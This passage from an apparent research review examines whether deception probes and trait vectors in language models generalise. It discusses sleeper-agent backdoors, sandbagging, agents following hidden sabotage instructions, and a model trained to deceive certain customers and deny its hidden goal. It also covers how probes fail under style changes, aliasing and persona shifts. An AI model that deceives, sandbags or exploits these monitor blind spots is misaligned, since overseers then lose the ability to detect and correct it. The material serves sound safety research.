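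*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona's direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical data. The steering raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to 51 per cent, while steering of the same strength in a random direction lowered it. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the persona's direction always measures misalignment, because steering away from it should then have made the model better behaved.

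This result comes from one training run per condition in a fairly small model, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, it gives forecasters a good reason to recheck the sign of the relationship whenever the training method changes. The sign also varied in the brain studies, where cingulate activity predicted rearrest in opposite directions for men and women.

### Trait vectors during training

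Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when trait vectors first appear. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from 17 published copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The copies were saved at different points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Early copies cannot follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked how he would act.

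Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They might exist earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model writes coherent text. The effect of the evil vector reached full strength early, while the effect of the humorous vector had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. This is a clear resemblance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective after the model learned which of two answers people prefer, but it still worked.

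A model that learns to predict stories and arguments has to distinguish villains from other characters, and the evil vector may reflect that ability. The vector provides a scale, but its existence does not show where a particular model falls on that scale, so it does not follow that OLMo-3 was evil after 0.22 per cent of its training.

Steering results are also averages. In one test, adding the evil vector raised answers' evil ratings by an average of 11 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. It had little effect on some answers and a large effect on others, so even intervening directly on the trait was a poor way to predict a single response.

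A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results, but its evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. Anyone using an early vector on a finished model would therefore have to test it on that model first.

### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Many studies of trait vectors judge behaviour by what a model writes about itself. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with personality vectors and gave it a 44-item personality questionnaire. The model's scores changed almost in proportion to the strength of steering for every vector except "dependable". This shows good control over the model's questionnaire answers, but Mischel's old objection still applies, that people's questionnaire scores often predict their actions poorly.

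Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B play economic games to test whether steering changes its decisions as well as the tone of its explanations. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 when the researchers added three times the altruism vector.

Subtracting the vector worked less well. Moderate amounts made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more than twice the vector made its offers of money rise again in two games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism. If so, a low altruism score would be weak evidence that a model is selfish.

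Steering also changed the model's words more than its choices. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay someone who lost $100 because of it. Under the strongest steering, another language model rated the model's answers three times as altruistic as before, but its payments rose by only 50%.

The mismatch was clearest for forgiveness. In one set of games, the model decided how much money to risk on a player who had already betrayed its trust. As the researchers added more of the forgiveness vector, the ratings of the model's answers rose, but its choices became less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it more often expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and focused on what it might gain by investing.

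This may be because the vector captured forgiving language, since the researchers selected the example answers by how forgiving the text seemed to a language model. The same language model also rated the steered answers, so any bias it had towards warm phrasing would have affected both stages. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this risk of circularity, and say that results might differ in other models and in games where players meet repeatedly. Building the vector from examples sorted by the amount of money sent would help show whether the mismatch comes from the labels or the model.

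## Do deception probes still work in situations they were not trained on?

Researchers have to train a deception probe on known lies. Models rarely lie unprompted in ways that researchers can verify, so most examples come from telling a model to lie or giving it a dishonest character to play. The probe then has to work on conversations in which nobody asked for a lie. If it has learned to detect a feature found only in prompted lies, it will do well on tests that use such lies but will be poor at detecting unprompted ones.

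### Probes trained on instructed lies

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers can build such a probe from a single question, by subtracting the activations for answering "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?" from the activations for answering "no". *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that Anthropic's probes detected sleeper agents with AUROCs above 0.99. But deliberately trained backdoors may be easier to detect than deception that a model learns by itself.

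Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried more realistic tests in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill's team trained its probes. For one probe, they paired true scientific statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They trained it to tell the two conditions apart using the activations over each statement, except its last five tokens. They trained another on short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

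The test scenarios were quite different from the training data. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. This is impressive because the first training set contained no lies. The researchers had inserted the true statements as the model's replies, so the probe can only have learned what differs when a model is instructed to be dishonest.

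The team admitted that the probe partly depends on "is the scenario deception related" and not only on whether the response is deceptive (quoted in Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). The team also did not think current probes were robust enough to be a defence by themselves, according to Mahadik and Skapars (2026) in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*

### Changes of style

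A probe can also fail when only the style of the answers changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. To produce the training data, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

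Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, such as sarcastic, childlike and formal. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 in the smallest model, 0.76 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.61 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the largest. Kumar attributes the drop to the probes having learned superficial differences between honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so fewer of those differences remain.

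In the largest model, most of the improvement after retraining came from reading a different layer of the network. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four, where its AUROC averaged 0.983. On the same four styles, the original probe, with no extra training data, averaged 0.485 at the original layer and 0.921 at the new one, so retraining added about 0.06. The varied examples may have helped in choosing the layer, but a company that trains its probe on one style has no way of knowing which layer will work for the others.

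An ordinary linear probe measures each activation along a single direction, defined by the probe's weights, and it scored almost 1 on Kumar's data. A probe restricted to the direction in which activations varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar also concludes from these lower scores that deception does not lie along any single direction, but they show only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variation.

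Kumar's tests across kinds of deception are better evidence against a universal direction. In the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.46 on role-played deception and 0.15 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive in 85 per cent of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer.

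### Detecting the instruction to lie

In Kumar's experiment, the models may have answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, despite being instructed to lie. In the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for these failed ones, so it was detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the falsehood of the answer. That could still be useful, for instance for finding out that someone has told a model to lie, but it would not help a user decide whether to believe an answer.

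*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar dataset where the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) differed. On a role-playing dataset, where the deception was in the content of the answers, the best probe scored 0.706. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.964 on the same kind of data, but in a much larger model, which may explain the difference.

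The system prompt used in a probe's training data can matter more than any other part of its design. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best all-purpose probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. To get close to it, a company would have to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

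Von Klinski's team built a test in which a probe could not use the system prompt to tell lies from true answers. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected true answers to the same questions from each model's ordinary assistant persona. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, although a model playing a flat-earther is arguably not lying.

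They also separated truth from obedience. In one set of questions, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is incorrect but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, including one for a probe that earlier researchers had trained on the model's answers to the question "Did you lie?".

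| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance in the last column, so they tended to rate a false statement that followed instructions as more honest than a true statement that went against them. The exception scored below chance on two of the other four tests.

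Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts, including questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer. They designed this training data to separate truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. There are probably other confounders that nobody has found. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for known confounders, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

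### When two labels describe the same probe

Failures like these may come from training data in which two properties always occur together. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports an early example, in which a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on statements containing "not". In September 2026, Jayabahu worked out an extreme case, using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

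| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains one probe to read the true value and another to read the prescribed answer, using only conversations with allies. The two labels are identical in those conversations, so both probes receive the same activations with the same labels, and the same training procedure gives them the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probes on more conversations with allies cannot show which property they read, because the labels agree there too.

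With rivals, the labels are opposites. Whenever the probe ranks two conversations correctly for the true value, it ranks them incorrectly for the prescribed answer. It follows that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true value

A truth probe that scores 0.01 on conversations with rivals therefore scores 0.99 as a probe for the prescribed answer. Someone who saw only the 0.01 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, or had stopped representing it.

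The labels no longer always match once the training data include conversations with rivals. Jayabahu trained truth probes with and without such conversations and tested both on new conversations with rivals. The models answered with letters whose meaning changed every time, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, trained on allies only | AUROC for truth, trained on both |
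|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The information was available in all four models, even where the first probe ranked almost everything backwards. Mistral had not really learned the game, and gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, so about half its answers were false. The probe trained on allies worked well on Mistral, which shows that a probe can still work under perfect aliasing, even though the aliasing leaves it unclear what the probe measures.

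Retraining a probe for every new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu varied the wording of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on a different wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies. Results from the retrained probes alone would have suggested that the change of wording altered how the model represents the truth.

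The probes trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the successful probes may have been reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, where Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was not just reading a copy. But no model deceived rivals reliably in that version. The remedy also needs labelled lies, and a company whose model has never been caught lying may have none.

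In most training sets, the labels overlap only partly. Suppose half the examples carry an instruction to be honest and half an instruction to deceive. If the model lies at a rate of *h* under the first instruction and *d* under the second, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in this share of examples:

½ × [(1 − *h*) + *d*]

In Kumar's data, *d* was at least about 0.59 to 0.71. If the models never lied when told to be honest, the two labels agreed in at least 80 to 86 per cent of examples. Only the examples where the model disobeyed can show which label the probe follows, and in Kumar's tests they suggested that it follows the instruction.

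### Restricting what a probe can use

If a probe fails because it has learned features that accompany deception only in its training set, one remedy is to stop it from using them. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on some of Goldowsky-Dill's scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on misleading reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

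They then broke the training activations down into principal components and kept the first 100. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. Using labelled examples from the test scenarios to choose components, they found sets of about 8 to 15 that raised the AUROC to 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. That data therefore contained enough information for a good detector, but an ordinary probe gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

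A company facing a new kind of deception would not have those labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore had another language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the difference, and rate how well that difference would carry over to other situations. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on the reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. It closed 78 per cent of the gap to the best result on the reports, but only 25 per cent on sandbagging.

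Mahadik and Skapars derive their directions from characters the model plays, rather than from the probe's training set. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions in its default persona and while playing eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of those averages. The probe's only inputs are an answer's positions along the first three components, called its persona coordinates.

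They made a similar set of coordinates for sycophancy and tested the method on five datasets for each behaviour. When the training and test sets were different datasets, probes using persona coordinates did better than ordinary probes for most pairs, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred worst. When both sets came from the same source, the persona-coordinate probes sometimes did worse. The test sets had only 22 to 201 examples each, so the individual comparisons are rough, but the general pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model.

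The choice between the two methods depends on what one expects real deception to be like. Subspace selection keeps only directions that matter in the training examples, so it cannot find a signal that those examples lack. Persona coordinates add information from outside the training examples, but they assume that a model deceiving of its own accord resembles one playing a spin doctor. Because there are only three coordinates, a probe has little room to learn shortcuts, but it also misses any sign of deception that they do not capture. Nobody has compared the methods on the same model and data, so we cannot tell from the published figures which is better.

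A set of persona coordinates made from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy. This is useful for detecting unwanted behaviour in general, but it suggests that the coordinates may measure something broader than deception. The default persona lay close to the honest characters, so a high score might partly mean that the model has moved away from its default persona. If so, the probe could wrongly flag the model as deceptive when a user asks for a story narrated by a villain.

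### A much larger training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far on unfamiliar tasks. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Half the transcripts contained a statement the model had reason to regard as false. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant gives a true or false reply.

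The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computing tasks. Some agents also had hidden instructions to carry out a second task that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" or a similar one, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Inserting the question means the probe is applied to text that resembles its training data, even when the task is unfamiliar.

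The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of innocent steps. The best probe for the largest Qwen model then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes kept improving as the training set grew, with no sign of levelling off.

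This is strong evidence that narrow training data caused many of the earlier failures. But the agents were still following hidden instructions. The researchers also set the threshold using innocent steps from the test itself, which a company could not do for a task it had never seen. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

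*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier detectors often failed on new types of lies, especially lies that the transcript alone does not reveal. Hollinsworth's team tested a probe on such lies using eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.90 or more for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one.

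The probe may have added little here, because questioning the models detected their lies about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Harm without lying

A model can do harm without saying anything it represents as false. It may recommend a dangerous dose because its training data were wrong, or mislead an investor with carefully chosen true statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements from the lies they study. Even a perfect detector of those lies would correctly flag neither case.

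Haralambiev makes a more worrying version of this argument, suggesting that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. A probe could therefore detect what he calls a liar, a model that represents its conduct as harmful and hides this, but not what he calls a fanatic, which represents the same conduct as right and so has no such conflict. Similarly, a perfect lie detector would not flag a terrorist who sincerely describes his attack as justified.

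Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to be hostile when someone asked about losing weight. The first just replied with hostility. The second gave a reason before doing so, such as protecting the user from a predatory industry. A probe on the middle layers flagged 96 per cent of the first version's cases and 21 per cent of the second's. But it also flagged 33 per cent of cases in the original model, which was not hostile, so it was a poor detector to begin with.

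A second probe read the activations after the model had written its reasons, on a scale where the average deceptive example scored 0 and the average honest one scored 1. The second version scored 10.05. A score so far above the honest examples is hard to interpret as a sign of sincerity, and suggests that the activations were unlike those used to calibrate the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the model's reasons with similar ones he had written, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. If the high score had reflected a settled belief that hostility is right, it should not have depended so much on the exact wording.

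Both versions also expressed their hostility openly, so neither was lying in the ordinary sense. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can become fanatics. But the argument holds without it, because a detector of inner conflict will miss any harm that doesn't involve inner conflict.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some fanatics. It applies if the triggers for the harmful behaviour are as unpredictable as the output of a cryptographic function. No one has shown that ordinary training produces such triggers, and a trigger such as a question about losing weight is easy to recognise. The proof also assumes that activations are no more informative than the prompt. This is doubtful, because a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe might be able to read the result.

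A company needs to assess harm directly, such as by checking whether advice is dangerous or whether an agent has changed files it was told to leave alone. These checks do not depend on how the model represents its conduct internally.

### From a deceptive response to a disposition to deceive

Even a perfect deception probe would only classify responses. In most of the experiments above, researchers had told the model to deceive, so a correct flag shows only that the model lies when instructed to. That is a disposition, but people worry most about whether a model would lie to protect a goal of its own, and researchers can't determine that from instructed lies, however many they collect.

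A lack of flags can also mislead. Hollinsworth's team trained one model to steer business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials when the prompt described a free user.

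The probe may have been right both times. The researchers suggest that the persona serving free users does not "believe" it has a hidden goal, so its denials would not be lies. But the same weights produced both personas, and the model was disposed to deceive business customers throughout. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of this disposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise warn that a probe used in pre-release testing may detect no risk while a harmful persona is inactive.

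To establish that a model is disposed to deceive under certain conditions, a researcher has to name the conditions, sample conversations that meet them, and estimate how often the model deceives. False alarms make that rate hard to estimate when lies are rare. Suppose a model lies in one of every 1,000 replies to business customers, and a probe has the same error rates as in the Bird Labs test. In 100,000 replies, the probe would flag 94 of the 100 lies and 1,998 honest replies, for a total of 2,092. If the model never lied, the probe would flag about 2,000 replies, with a standard deviation of 44.

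People could read the flagged replies, but only about one in 22 would be a lie, and in a case like Bird Labs they could not tell from the text of a denial whether it was false. The comparison also assumes that the false-alarm rate is exactly 2 per cent for both models. If customers began writing in a different style and the rate rose to 2.1 per cent, an honest model would produce slightly more flags than the lying model does at 2 per cent.

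## How can an internal cause be told from a correlate or an artefact?

When a probe scores high each time a model lies, the score may come from whatever causes the lie. It may also come from a correlate, which accompanies lying without causing it, such as an instruction in the prompt to lie. Or it may be an artefact, a result that the method of analysis would have produced anyway. Unlike an artefact, a correlate can help predict the behaviour for as long as the two occur together, but changing the behaviour requires knowing its cause.

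### A dead salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations. They asked the fish to decide what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels. Sixteen voxels passed the significance threshold, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

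The threshold was *p* < 0.001, which noise alone passes about once in a thousand tests, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. A typical fMRI scan has about 130,000 voxels, which should produce about 130 at the same threshold. Neighbouring voxels also tend to share noise, partly because researchers blur the images before analysing them, so false positives often form clumps that look like active regions.

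The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Limiting the chance of any false positive in the salmon scan to 5 per cent would require *p* < 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett's team used two less crude corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed with either correction, even when the team relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

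The dead salmon study shows that researchers who run thousands of tests have to correct for the number of tests. It does not show that fMRI is unreliable in general, although many people cite it as evidence of this. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame this misreading on the study's only brain image, which shows the active voxels before correction. The corrected result appeared only in the text. They scanned a second dead salmon and again found active clusters before correction and none after.

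Thresholds can also create false disagreements. Taylor and colleagues discuss a project in which about 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data. The teams often disagreed about which regions were active, but most of their maps were similar before thresholding and differed mainly in the strength of the effects. In another analysis of the same data, leaving out one more participant from a group of fewer than 50 reduced the number of significant clusters by 25 per cent in one case and increased it by 18 per cent in another. So when one study of psychopathy reports a difference in a region and another does not, their results before thresholding may be similar.

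### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers replaced all of BERT's trained weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned about language. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged the activations for each sentence, and trained a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance on sentences left out of its training.

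A random network can still pass on information about its input. The words "awful" and "superb" produce different activations even when the network's weights are arbitrary, and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews. A probe on another random network may well succeed too, because the information about the words is real, whereas a second scan of the salmon would probably pick out different voxels. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network had computed whether the review was favourable.

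To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare the trained network with many random copies of it. They train a probe on each copy in the same way and count how many of these probes do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. With *B* random copies, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 8/101, or 0.08. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach significance at the 5 per cent level.

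The researchers applied this test to three kinds of information:

- Sentiment. With 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction.
- Parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
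- The location of places. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations that a small model called Pythia-160m produced for place names. Here the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. By the last layer this had fallen to about 38 per cent in the random copies, and the trained model did clearly better.

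The probes gave no good evidence that training had added information about sentiment to what the words already supplied, but these results do not show that BERT lacks such information. The third experiment kept the embeddings, so it tested instead what the later layers add to them. A researcher therefore has to choose a comparison that fits the claim.

A deception probe that detects only the instruction to lie could easily work better on a trained model than on a copy with random weights, because the trained model processes that instruction in ways the random copy does not. Comparing the two helps to rule out artefacts, but not correlates of this kind.

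### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance or on a missing correction | The salmon's 16 active voxels |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear probe for a property that is present when exactly one of two signals is on, which can be right about only three of the four combinations |
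| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | A probe trained only on conversations with allies, which may read either the true value or the prescribed answer |
| Mismatch: the measurement is not about what the researcher claims | A probe can read sentiment from a layer, and the researcher reports that the layer computes sentiment |

More data reduces estimation error, and a more flexible probe may fix misspecification, but neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. A quantity is identifiable if the kind of evidence available could single out one answer. In the game with allies and rivals, that evidence must include conversations with rivals.

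### Information that is present but unused

The last failure in the table is common because probes measure what information someone can read from a network, which may not be information the network uses. Similarly, the ink on a banknote carries information about where the note has been, but a shopkeeper doesn't use that information when accepting the note.

Researchers must first check that the probe has not memorised the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 3. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with each word.

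| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network did nearly as well on the control task, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but the gap between its real-task and control-task accuracy was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

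Later researchers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table, with no learned weights, can solve the control task for any word that appeared in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so it does not measure memorisation alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the method as a baseline, and it remains in use, but a probe that passes shows only that the information is present in the network.

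To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to read a property and then removed the direction it relied on. If *u* is that direction, with length 1, the altered activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

For example, removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose projection onto that direction is 0. The team then trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

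In this test, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it normally predicted about 94 per cent of them correctly. The table shows the effect of removing each property, and of removing an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
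| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read where phrases start from BERT's last layer, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. They suggest that BERT may use it at an earlier stage, leaving traces in the last layer. Removing detailed part-of-speech information severely harmed word prediction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the experiment as showing that removing part-of-speech information had little effect, but the reported results show this only for phrase boundaries.

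The last column matters because removing anything can damage a network. To erase detailed parts of speech, the team had to remove 585 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random cut accuracy from 94 to 56 per cent. Only the further fall to 12 per cent is evidence that parts of speech themselves matter. Erasing the grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 dimensions, which cut accuracy to 7 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for random directions. So little of the activation remained in either case that the comparison is hard to interpret.

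### Injuries as experiments

Researchers may not remove part of a person's brain to see whether he becomes violent, but injuries sometimes provide a rough substitute for that experiment. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived, but his friends said he was "no longer Gage". His doctor, John Harlow, later wrote that Gage had been capable and well balanced but had become fitful, profane and impatient.

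The evidence for this story is weak. Harlow published his main description of the change in 1868, eight years after Gage died. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan checked later accounts against the surviving records and found that writers had added drunkenness, brutality and other faults without good evidence. Gage also spent about seven years driving stagecoaches in Chile, steady work that would have been difficult for someone with no self-control. Nobody examined his brain after his death, so researchers have estimated the damage from his skull, and they disagree about whether it reached both frontal lobes. Gage's case suggests that frontal damage can change a person's character, at least for a time, but it is not evidence that such damage causes crime.

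The Vietnam Head Injury Study is much better evidence. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 American veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. Men with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes scored higher on a scale of aggression and violence than the uninjured men and than men with wounds elsewhere in the brain. The comparison with other wounded men helps to separate the effect of damage to this area from the general effects of a penetrating head wound, much as removing random directions from BERT served as a control.

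These findings are stronger evidence of a cause than a difference between prisoners and volunteers is. In civilian life, men who drink heavily or get into fights are more likely to injure their heads, so injury and violence may be linked because violence leads to injury. Where shrapnel hits a soldier depends much less on his character. When someone's behaviour changes after an injury, his genes and childhood cannot explain the change, because they are the same before and after. Other consequences of the injury, such as pain, unemployment and medication, might explain it.

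Even so, most men with such injuries did not become violent. About 14 per cent of the veterans with frontal damage got into fights or damaged property, compared with about 4 per cent of the uninjured men. Even if the damage caused the whole difference, it led to this behaviour in only about one man in ten, so a real cause can still be a poor basis for predicting what one person will do.

### Different injuries, one network

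People who turn to crime after brain damage often have damage in different places. Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for what these places share. They mark each person's lesion on a standard brain and use scans of healthy people at rest to find which regions are normally connected to that spot. They then check whether these networks overlap more than the networks of lesions that caused other symptoms.

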